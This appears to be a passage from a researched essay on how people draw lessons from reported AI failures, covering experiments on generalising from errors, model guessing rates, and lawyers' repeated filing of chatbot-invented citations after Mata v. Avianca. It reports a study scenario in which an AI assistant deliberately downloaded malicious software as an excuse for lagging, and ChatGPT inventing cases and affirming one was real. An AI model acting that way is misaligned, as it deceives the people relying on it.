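| Participants | Failure in the article | What they then judged | Average rating, algorithm | Average rating, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Arkansas cut a disabled woman's care | Disability benefits in Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity | Britain's welfare system miscalculated payments | Social Security benefits in Arkansas | 4.81 | 4.30 |
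| 202 people with training or jobs in computing | Michigan wrongly accused a man of unemployment fraud | Fraud checks in their own state | 5.30 | 4.78 |

In each experiment the gap was about half a point, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap is modest, though. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating roughly 60 per cent of the time. The computing professionals generalised about as much as everyone else.

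Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as all alike. People tend to notice differences within groups they belong to and overlook them in other groups, and few people think of themselves as belonging with algorithms. In a further experiment, 502 people rated the algorithms that do this kind of work around the country as more similar to each other than the people who do it are (5.60 against 4.46). That difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected failures. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

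Two changes to the text made the gap disappear. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The average rating for a second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because someone who simply disliked algorithms would have no reason to judge the second one less harshly after learning that it differed from the first. But the added text was so emphatic that it almost told participants which answer to give.

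In the other experiment, the second algorithm only made a first calculation and a person made the final decision. Participants expected about as many errors from this arrangement as from a person working alone (4.30 against 4.60), and fewer than from an algorithm working alone (5.39). Their confidence could be misplaced, since the lawyers who filed citations invented by chatbots were also supposed to check the chatbots' work.

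Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments show that people expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second official, but not how far the article had raised either expectation. Some of the gap may have existed before they read it. Several of the studies reduce this problem by telling all participants that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are inaccurate. The comparison is also slightly odd, because a state can use one algorithm to process every claim but can't use one clerk that way, and readers may have dismissed the clerk as an exception. In another of the studies, the gap was clear only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology, though they were more than a small minority.

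### Who pays for too broad a lesson?

People can't choose whether a person or an algorithm calculates their benefits, but they can choose not to apply. Longoni and colleagues had 700 people read about a failure elsewhere, by either an algorithm or a person, and rate how likely they would be to apply in their own state if they needed the service, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For each service, those who read about an algorithm said they would be less likely to apply. Their average rating for disability benefits was 3.15, compared with 2.63 among those who read about a person. The averages were 3.97 and 2.93 for cash aid to families, which the researchers asked parents and expectant parents about, and 4.36 and 3.56 for help with consumer complaints.

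If a mistake in Michigan leads a mother not to claim money her family is entitled to, her caution costs them a lot. But participants only stated their intentions, and expecting errors explained just 25 to 30 per cent of the difference in each experiment. The rest must have some other source, perhaps a dislike of having a machine decide. Because every group read about a failure, we can't tell whether the news stories contributed to that part.

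How a headline describes the failure may also matter. In another experiment, people read about the same miscalculation by an algorithm, a person or a named brand. They expected another algorithm to fail (5.14) more than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A headline that names the company might therefore stop readers from blaming all AI. But it might also lead them to draw too narrow a lesson, as did the participant in the risk-card experiment who paid for ChatGPT and assumed that the bad replies came from a worse product.

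Other experiments suggest that people generalise widely about AI, though not always more than they do about humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied misconduct instead of error. Participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant was unnamed, reading about a chatbot lowered their opinion of chatbot assistants in general about as much as reading about a human lowered their opinion of human assistants. In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general after one AI's misconduct, but they no longer thought worse of humans in general after one human's. Seeing the assistant as an individual seems to have stopped participants from generalising about humans but not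 about AIs.

People also carry some of their expectations from one task to the next when they use a single system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in different orders and saw the correct answer after every attempt. When they rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. So someone who had just watched it fail at grammar began with too little faith in its answers about pictures. However, these participants saw the errors happen, which may affect people differently from reading about them.

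### Silly mistakes and hard problems

A reader's conclusion also depends on what the AI got wrong. Most people would forgive a new colleague for failing at a difficult tax calculation but worry if the colleague couldn't add 7 and 5. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge AI the same way, assuming that whatever is easy for a human is easy for an AI.

Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent correctly, and its accuracy was almost unrelated to this measure of difficulty. It missed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could solve and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong.

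The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results instead expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder. They tried ten problems themselves and then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Their estimates fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest problems to about 65 per cent on the hardest. People who made the same predictions about a random human showed a steeper fall, from 85 to 30 per cent. So participants didn't treat ChatGPT exactly like a person, but they still relied on human difficulty, which didn't help predict ChatGPT's results.

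Next, the researchers told participants whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem and asked them to revise an estimate. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, a statistically significant but modest difference. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, as solving a hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

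The same habit can make people trust an AI too much. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, then saw the result. The AI solved 66 per cent of the problems, whether easy or hard. Humans solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 rounds, 34 per cent of participants who saw the AI presented with a name and a typing effect still gave it every problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw it presented as a black box. Seeing the AI beat humans at hard problems had apparently convinced some people that it was better at easy ones too.

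ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and today's leading models would make few mistakes on school mathematics. The experiment is still relevant because it studies how people reason from a mistake, and a better model doesn't change that. It would be less relevant if current models' errors more closely matched what people find difficult, because then the participants' assumption would be roughly right.

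Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that parents use on the website ParentData.org. It matches each question to a stock of answers that humans have checked. When it fails, it typically misunderstands the question and gives a good answer to a different one. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person might make the first mistake.

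The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were useless. For 451 people the useless answers were fairly reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other 454 they were strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally unhelpful. The strange answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the strange answers, 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen the reasonable ones.

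The researchers also tracked whether people used Dewey. Within three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) had asked it a question. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but its direction is consistent with the groups' choice of link. Parents rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who stayed away probably missed useful answers.

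This habit matters more for public failure reports than for errors people encounter themselves, because the press prefers surprising errors. A chatbot that gets a child's spelling question wrong is funnier than one that misreads a clause in a pension contract. If readers treat absurd mistakes as especially strong evidence, they will overinterpret the reports that spread furthest.

### How much should one mistake change your mind?

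A calculation with invented numbers shows where the inference goes wrong. Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is equally likely to have high or low ability, then reads that it failed at one task. With equal starting odds, the probability of low ability is the chance that a low-ability system would fail, divided by the sum of the chances for both kinds of system. If people find the task easy, the reader might set these chances at 0.30 for a low-ability system and 0.02 for a high-ability one, so the probability of low ability would be 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or 94 per cent.

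| The reader's assumption | Chance of failure if ability is high | Chance of failure if ability is low | Probability of low ability after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed task is easy for people, so it is easy for AI | 0.02 | 0.30 | 94% |
| The failed task is hard for people, so it is hard for AI | 0.50 | 0.80 | 62% |
| Human difficulty says nothing about AI, so both tasks are alike | 0.10 | 0.25 | 71% |

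If the last row is correct, the reader should move to 71 per cent after either failure. A reader who judges mistakes by how hard the task is for people will overreact to the silly mistake and underreact to the sophisticated one. The underreaction is easier to miss. When ECRI's chatbot approved a dangerous position for a surgical electrode, most readers wouldn't have known the right answer either, so they may have found the mistake forgivable. On these assumptions, it was as informative as a mistake in simple arithmetic.

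The reader's mistake then affects other decisions. After the silly failure, the reader would expect the AI to fail at a hard task 78 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.80 plus 0.06 × 0.50). Someone who knew that human difficulty was irrelevant would expect 21 per cent. The reader already expected 65 per cent before the failure, so the failure added to a difference that mostly existed already. This reader would avoid using the AI for hard tasks, where people most need help.

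Real people may change their estimates less than the calculation suggests. In their experiment with three tasks, Biswas and colleagues found that people adjusted their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as much as the rules of probability require. A reader who made half the adjustment after the silly mistake would end at 72 per cent, which is almost exactly right. That would be luck, because making half the adjustment after the sophisticated mistake would leave them at 56 per cent, further from the right answer than when they started. People may also react less cautiously to a dramatic story than to 30 quick trials on a screen.

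Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that it is irrational to judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for people. Most users know very little about how an AI was trained, so what they know about people is a reasonable place to start. Judging each task separately would eventually be more accurate, but it would take far more experience than most people have with a new tool. The problem arises when people keep their starting assumption despite evidence against it, as did a third of those who worked with the AI that had a name.

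### When is it right to generalise?

Some of this generalisation is reasonable. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. But many companies build their chatbots on the same few models, so an airline's assistant and a bank's may have the same weakness. Models from rival developers also learn in similar ways from much of the same text, so a reader who hears that one chatbot invented a dose is right to suspect the others.

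Figures on guessing show how far that suspicion should go. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks each model 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises it for guessing when it could have admitted that it didn't know (Artificial Analysis, 2025). One result is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it can't answer correctly. In November 2026 this rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In the firm's October tests, it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, though the models didn't all run at the same effort setting.

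All four models sometimes invent an answer, so a reader who learns this about one can expect it of the others. But how often they do it varies almost fifteenfold, so a reader can't infer one model's rate from another's. Knowing which company made the model isn't enough either, because the rates of the two Google models differ by a factor of nearly three.

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model with the lowest rate, 1 per cent. A model that answered 65 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59 per cent of the rest would give about 21 wrong answers. One that answered 40 correctly and guessed on 4 per cent of the rest would give only about 2 wrong answers, but also 25 fewer correct ones. Someone who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer the first model, but the man with the bad back, who can't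 judge a dose by looking at it, would be safer with the second.

Even products that are all called chatbots can fail in different ways. Dewey is a chatbot, but it shows parents answers that humans have already checked, so it shouldn't invent a dose. It could still misread a question about a baby and show the correct dose for an older child. A parent who had learned from the painkiller story that chatbots make up numbers would be looking for the wrong fault. A parent who had learned to compare the answer with the packet would be protected against both errors.

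This suggests that the lesson of one failure applies to another system only as far as that system is likely to share the cause. Readers can judge this only if they know the cause, which most short reports leave out. The experiment on government algorithms suggests that a sentence about which systems share the fault could change what readers conclude, much as the wording of a near miss does, but the sentence would have to be true. Telling people that chatbots have little in common would make them less worried about other chatbots, which would be a mistake when the failure is an invented answer.

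### Lessons that go out of date

For a while, the best-known chatbot error was miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". ChatGPT and other chatbots often answered two instead of three. Dreyfuss and Raux cite this as a failure at a task that almost anyone can do, at a time when ChatGPT could pass an exam for business students. The mistake is understandable, because a language model processes text in chunks that usually contain several letters, not letter by letter.

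Leading models now count the letters in "strawberry" correctly, so the lesson that chatbots can't do this is out of date. Some people concluded that chatbots are stupid, which was never a good inference, and anyone who still believes it may be missing a lot of useful help. The lesson that a chatbot can fail at something easy while succeeding at something hard has lasted better, because it describes a pattern and doesn't depend on one example.

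A corrected error can also reassure people too much. Someone who asks a new chatbot the strawberry question and gets the right answer may conclude that the old problems are fixed. With the invented numbers above, success at an easy task should raise the probability of high ability only from 50 to 58 per cent, and by even less if the developer worked on that question because it was famous. An unfamiliar word would be a better test, and a task the person needs done would be better still.

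Rates go out of date even faster than examples. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. A person who learned that month to distrust chatbots on obscure facts had learned something true of nearly all of them. The following September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and the next version, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

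Improvement isn't guaranteed, either. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent is higher than the 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, although the firm may have revised its test in between. A user who read in September that OpenAI's models had become much less prone to guessing might have become less careful just before the trend stopped.

In aviation, pilots can learn from a published correction that a warning no longer applies. A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake has no such follow-up, and often doesn't show which version of the model made the mistake. If the developer fixes the painkiller answer in June, the man's post may still be circulating in September. A reader who tries the same question and gets the right dose may decide that the problem has been fixed. That could be true for the painkiller, but the reader could still get a dangerous answer about cough syrup.

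## Did publicity about invented court citations stop lawyers from repeating the error?

Lawyers continued to cite invented cases after one such failure became famous throughout their profession in 2023. It is much harder to tell whether publicity made the error rarer than it would otherwise have been. Lawyers still come closest to a real-life test of whether publicity prevents repeated AI errors, because the failure was so widely known, the precaution was obvious (looking up a case before citing it), and judges have described many of the repeats in writing.

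### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by an international treaty. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. But Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases.

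According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and press reports but did not know that it made things up. He assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his point, then asked for federal cases that agreed, and then for more. ChatGPT invented the cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023 after reading it only for style.

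Two weeks later, Avianca told the court that it couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had already looked for one of them, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, but he supposed that the decision was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed. His accounts of when he asked conflict. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and they didn't admit this until 25 May.

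Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He criticised them most for defending the invented cases after several warnings, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March. Castel intended the fine to deter other lawyers too. He took the heavy publicity into account and thought these lawyers were unlikely to repeat the error.

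Accounts differ on how many cases ChatGPT invented, but six is the safest figure for complete opinions. The lawyers admitted that six opinions were invented. Avianca had listed seven decisions it couldn't find, and Castel ordered the lawyers to produce nine. The legal scholar Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, gives nine as the number of fakes, but Castel didn't describe all nine as fake in his ruling. The citation for one, *Zicherman*, leads to a different case, although the Supreme Court did once decide a case of that name. Castel didn't say that the other two were invented, and Schwartz testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on his research service. The fake *Varghese* opinion also cites at least four more cases that don't exist, and one database may have reached its total of ten by adding four to the six.

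The case reached the front page of the *New York Times* (Above the Law, *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court*, 2023). Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, hoped that the story would spread widely and "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. Two years later, he wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he had "naively assumed" the publicity would have this effect.

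### What courts have recorded since

Willison changed his mind because of a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. It had 116 entries when Willison wrote about it in May 2025. It had grown to 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data.

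These totals cover the whole world, and an entry may record only a warning. Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves without a lawyer. They have no legal training, often can't afford a research service, and have no law licence to lose. Few of them are likely to have read about *Mata* in the legal press.

Two analyses of the database, a year apart, separate the groups. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford study, used the entries up to early October 2025. Vaquill counted the entries again on 12 October 2026.

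| American decisions in the database | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Involving lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Involving people representing themselves | 160 | 885 |
| Lawyers' share of the two groups | 42% | 40% |

Vaquill counted 4 decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026. Vaquill's total of 225 through the end of 2025 can be roughly checked against Charlotin's count. A federal appeals court wrote in February 2026 that Charlotin had identified 239 American cases involving lawyers.

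The lawyers' share barely changed during the year. Lawyers had heard far more about the problem than the general public and had more to lose. If the publicity and punishments had worked much better on them, their share should have fallen. There is therefore no sign that lawyers were learning faster than people representing themselves, but this is a weak test because AI use may have grown faster among lawyers.

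### Can errors become rarer while the count rises?

As with the pharmacists' records of dangerous doses, a rising count doesn't prove that nobody learned. The number of cases that courts find is the product of three things:

cases found = AI-assisted filings × error rate × chance of detection

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 briefs written with AI in one year, and 50 contain invented citations, an error rate of 0.05 per cent. A few years later they file 1,000,000 such briefs, and 200 contain invented citations. The count has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen by 60 per cent, to 0.02 per cent.

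That example assumes that somebody catches every error. If the share caught changed, the same counts could reflect a large fall or a large rise in the error rate. If courts caught half of the errors in the first year and all of them later, the 50 and 200 cases found would represent 100 and 200 errors, and the rate would have fallen by 80 per cent. If they caught all of them at first and a fifth later, the same cases would represent 50 and 1,000 errors, and the rate would have doubled.

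Figures on lawyers' use of AI are too rough to settle the question. The Marshall Project (2024) cites a magazine's survey of 100 large law firms, 41 of which said they were using generative AI in their daily business. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms used it at work for at least one purpose. Because the first survey counted firms and the second counted lawyers, comparing them doesn't give a rate of growth. Neither survey counted briefs, so a lawyer who tidies emails with a chatbot counts the same as one who drafts every motion with it.

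Vaquill's count for lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The error rate could have fallen in that time only if the number of AI-assisted filings multiplied by the chance of detection grew by even more. This is possible, because lawyers who already used AI may have started using it in many more briefs, but so much growth in a single year seems unlikely.

Detection has probably improved too, partly because judges and opposing lawyers learned from stories like *Mata* to look for invented cases. The publicity may therefore have raised the count even if it also made some lawyers more careful. Charlotin has built software that checks citations automatically, and in one Kansas case it identified at least two invented citations in a brief that the court had made no finding about.

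Some invented citations get past a judge. Rodriguez describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited nonexistent cases. The problem was discovered on appeal. A California judge admitted that he was persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the authorities cited in a brief until he tried to read them.

Fortune (2025) wrote that lawyers had not heeded the warning, but it also called the cases outliers and argued that most lawyers who use AI check its citations. That could well be right, since a few hundred decisions in three years is a tiny number compared with all the briefs that American lawyers file. But nobody knows how many briefs contained invented citations that went unchallenged, so the claim is unproven.

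Court filings are mostly public, so a researcher could get much closer to an answer by running a random sample of briefs from each year since 2022 through a citation checker. This would measure errors per brief without relying on a judge or an opponent to notice them. It wouldn't explain any change in the rate, because lawyers might have learned to check their citations or chatbots might have begun to invent fewer cases.

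### What did the lawyers say?

Courts usually ask lawyers to explain themselves, and 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collects some of their answers from court records. Some lawyers said they hadn't known about the risk. About two years after *Mata*, a California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000 said he had not been aware that AI often invents legal sources, and a New York lawyer claimed to have had no idea that such tools could fabricate cases.

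A Louisiana lawyer tried to check her citations but used a Westlaw product without realising that it included AI. Westlaw is one of the two big legal research services, and lawyers have trusted it for decades. Someone who had learned from the news that ChatGPT invents cases might easily have made the same mistake, because that warning was about a different product.

Other lawyers knew they were supposed to check. One in Washington had used a tool from LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, and admitted ignoring its warning to double-check the citations. A firm in Michigan said it had a strict verification process, but that the process broke down when the firm lost its internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline.

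According to 404 Media, the lawyers most often blamed an assistant. A Florida lawyer had hired a freelance paralegal, a Texas lawyer had relied on a law clerk, and a Hawaii lawyer had paid another attorney by the day. These lawyers could have known about *Mata* and still not suspected that a chatbot had helped with the brief. LoDuca was in the same position when he signed Schwartz's work. A warning would have helped them only if it told lawyers to check every citation, whoever wrote it, rather than just what ChatGPT told them.

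The Texas lawyer responded by banning his staff from using AI and telling them to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. The ban prevents them from using AI even where it works well, and he can't easily enforce it. The printouts would expose an invented case even if somebody broke the ban.

These explanations may be unreliable, because the lawyers gave them to judges who were about to decide their punishment. Castel refused to believe parts of Schwartz's account. Lawyers can also benefit legally from claiming ignorance. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the issue without a request from the other side can impose sanctions only for bad faith. Rodriguez describes how a judge applied this rule to a lawyer who had filed three fake cases sent to him by his client Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former attorney. The judge did not sanction the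 lawyer, because he had believed that another attorney found the cases.

In the Stanford study, Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices in the 114 decisions. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40 per cent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. These lawyers often have no librarian, no junior colleague to check citations and, like Schwartz, no full research subscription. But small practices also make up much of the profession, and Pfefferkorn doesn't compare their share of the errors with their share of court filings. Five lawyers appeared in more than one decision, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Some may have filed their later briefs before anyone objected to the first.

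Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong, and concluded that some lawyers never read the news stories about these errors and later appear in one themselves. The law librarian Carla Wale told a reporter that she was surprised people were still doing this "when it's been in the news", according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Both assume that the main obstacle is getting the message to lawyers, as it clearly was for some.

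### A partner who knew the rule

Matthew Reeves, a partner at Butler Snow, an American firm with several hundred lawyers, had heard the warnings about invented citations. In May 2025, while the firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system, he used ChatGPT to find support for two routine points about gathering evidence and pasted the results into two motions without checking them. Five of the citations were wrong or invented. His colleague William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, signed and filed them, and later told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added.

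Butler Snow adopted an AI policy in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* ruling. The policy required lawyers to get written approval before using generative AI and to verify its output independently, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. The judge's order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), also mentions repeated internal warnings. Reeves told the court that he knew about the firm's restrictions and had not complied with them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025).

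Reeves had taken the first three of the five steps from a report to fewer errors, but he failed at the fourth. He knew of the danger and that it applied to him, but he didn't act on it. Another news story would hardly have helped. Cranford's habit mattered just as much, because it meant that nobody checked the most senior person's additions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and the head of their group, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It did not punish the firm, which it said had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The court also wrote that the reprimands and modest fines that other courts had imposed were proving to be "insufficient deterrents".

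The firm's policy may still have worked on everyone else. EDRM reports that outside lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the firm's filings and found no other invented or misdescribed cases. But 330 filings are too few to rule out a rare error. If 1 filing in 2,000 contained an invented case, as in the first year of the example above, a random sample of 330 would include no such filing about 85 per cent of the time.

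Other firms have had similar trouble. Gordon Rees, one of America's largest, expanded its training after one of its lawyers filed invented citations in a bankruptcy case. In September 2025 it began requiring a citation check on every brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. Within months, according to Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026), an opponent in another case accused the firm of filing invented citations again, though the accusation is unproven. In a New York appeal, a lawyer admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers must personally confirm AI output, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026).

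### Would heavier penalties work?

Rodriguez argues that lawyers keep making the error because the punishments are too weak to deter them. He applies a theory of deterrence in which a punishment works if it is certain, severe and swift. He thinks that Rule 11, the federal rule that makes lawyers answerable for what they file, falls short on all three.

- Punishment is uncertain because judges disagree about whether an honest mistake is enough, and some only issue a warning.
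- It is usually mild. Fines in the cases he studied ran from $250 to $7,500, although one court ordered a lawyer to pay $85,567.75 towards the other side's costs.
- It can be slow, or never come. A party that wants to ask for sanctions must first give the other side 21 days' notice, and a lawyer who withdraws the filing in that time escapes them. This is known as the safe harbour.

Vaquill's figures support the first two points. Of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money above a dollar. The median sum is $3,000. If a lawyer who never checks citations had a 1 in 50 chance of having to pay $3,000 for each brief, the expected cost would be $60 a brief, less than many lawyers charge for half an hour. If checking the citations took an hour, a lawyer who considered only fines would save money by not checking.

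Few lawyers think only about fines. Publicity hurt the Hawaii lawyer far more than the $100 fine did. The lawyer told 404 Media that a local news article about it had spread through the district and was bad for business. An opposing attorney had even brought it up in court. But the lawyer also said that other attorneys had been sanctioned without anyone noticing, so the threat of bad publicity is as uneven as the threat of a fine.

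Rodriguez wants to judge every lawyer by what a reasonable one would have done, remove the safe harbour for invented cases, and let courts order compensation more freely. He would also define a proper check as confirming that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and reviewing the argument for logic and merit. This definition might help the most, because it turns "be careful with AI" into specific tasks.

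His case has two weaknesses. The main evidence that sanctions have failed is the growing number of decisions, which can't show whether the error rate has risen or fallen. And a threat works best on people who know they are taking a risk. It can't have much effect on a lawyer who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine, though it might persuade a lawyer who relies on a paralegal's work to start checking it. A few lawyers don't respond even to a direct threat. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* reports that a lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* kept filing false citations, apparently undeterred by the judge's warnings about sanctions.

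Removing the safe harbour would also bring more errors into the open but give lawyers less reason to correct them promptly, a trade-off familiar from aviation. A lawyer who quietly withdraws a bad brief has turned a harmful error into something like a near miss, and the court may never hear of it. If no judge writes about the error, it won't enter the database, and other lawyers can't learn from it. Some courts already give lighter penalties to people who admit their errors. Vaquill reports that when a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* similarly argues that sanctions should be proportionate to the conduct, because real deterrence doesn't require overreach.

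### Rules, reminders and software

Some courts have tried to make lawyers check before they file. Florida's new rule requires filings to verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in 2023 but decided against it. Pfefferkorn wants every court to make lawyers declare that they understand AI can make mistakes and have educated their staff, and every state bar to require training in AI research tools. Pfefferkorn concedes that some lawyers would sign and still file invented cases.

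One advantage of a certificate over a news story is that the lawyer sees it on the day of filing. It might have made Reeves pause, although his firm's policy had not. It might also have made Cranford wonder whether he could honestly vouch for his supervisor's citations. No court seems to have tested this by comparing error rates before and after requiring certificates.

Judges have also begun to order lawyers to spread the lesson themselves. In January 2026, a Florida court required those responsible for two invented cases to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience, according to Charlotin. The same month, a Philadelphia judge told a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). These orders fit the research on computer users, who learned security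 lessons mostly from people they knew. Lawyers may pay more attention to a colleague who describes the hearing in person than to an article about a stranger in New York.

Software could protect even lawyers who have never heard of *Mata*. A court could run every brief through a citation checker when it is filed and send back any that failed. An invented citation is much easier to catch than a wrong drug dose, because the checker only has to look up whether a case of that name appears at that volume and page. Like removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards, this check wouldn't depend on anyone's memory or caution.

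Research companies have also tried to remove the hazard from the AI itself by having it draw on a database of real cases. Magesh and colleagues found in a 2025 article, cited by UNC Law Library, that such tools still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. They compared the tools with GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so current rates may be much lower, though evidently not zero. Vaquill reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's AI tool CoCounsel, warned that the risk persists even with tools from trusted companies.

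A checker that only confirms that a case exists would also miss real cases that are misquoted or cited for claims they don't support. One of the five citations in the Alabama motions used the name of a real case, *United States v. Baker*, to support a claim about the right to gather evidence, but the real *Baker* is an appeal about a criminal sentence. ChatGPT's *Varghese* opinion likewise cites six real decisions, with correct names and citations, that don't contain the words it quotes or don't support its argument. A person or a much better program has to read the case to catch these errors.

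## What do AI companies disclose about their failures, and who has learned from it?

A judge or opposing lawyer can look up an invented citation because it appears in a court file. But when an AI company's model misbehaves during testing, the evidence is usually in the company's logs. Other people learn about it only if the company notices and discloses it, or if someone outside the company encounters the results.

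Brundage and others (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, described why a company might prefer not to disclose a failure. Disclosure can hurt the company, through bad press for example, while everyone who learns from it benefits.

Suppose ten companies each have one failure a year. Disclosing it costs a company $10 million and saves each of the other nine $3 million, because they avoid the same mistake. If all ten disclose, each pays $10 million and saves $27 million. But a company that keeps quiet while the other nine disclose still saves $27 million and pays nothing. If all ten reason this way, none of them discloses and none learns from the others' failures.

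A company that expects nothing in return for disclosing a failure should still disclose it if the failure is likely enough to come out anyway. If disclosing costs $10 million and being found out costs $25 million, disclosing costs less on average once the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent (10 ÷ 25).

### One break-in and the searches that followed

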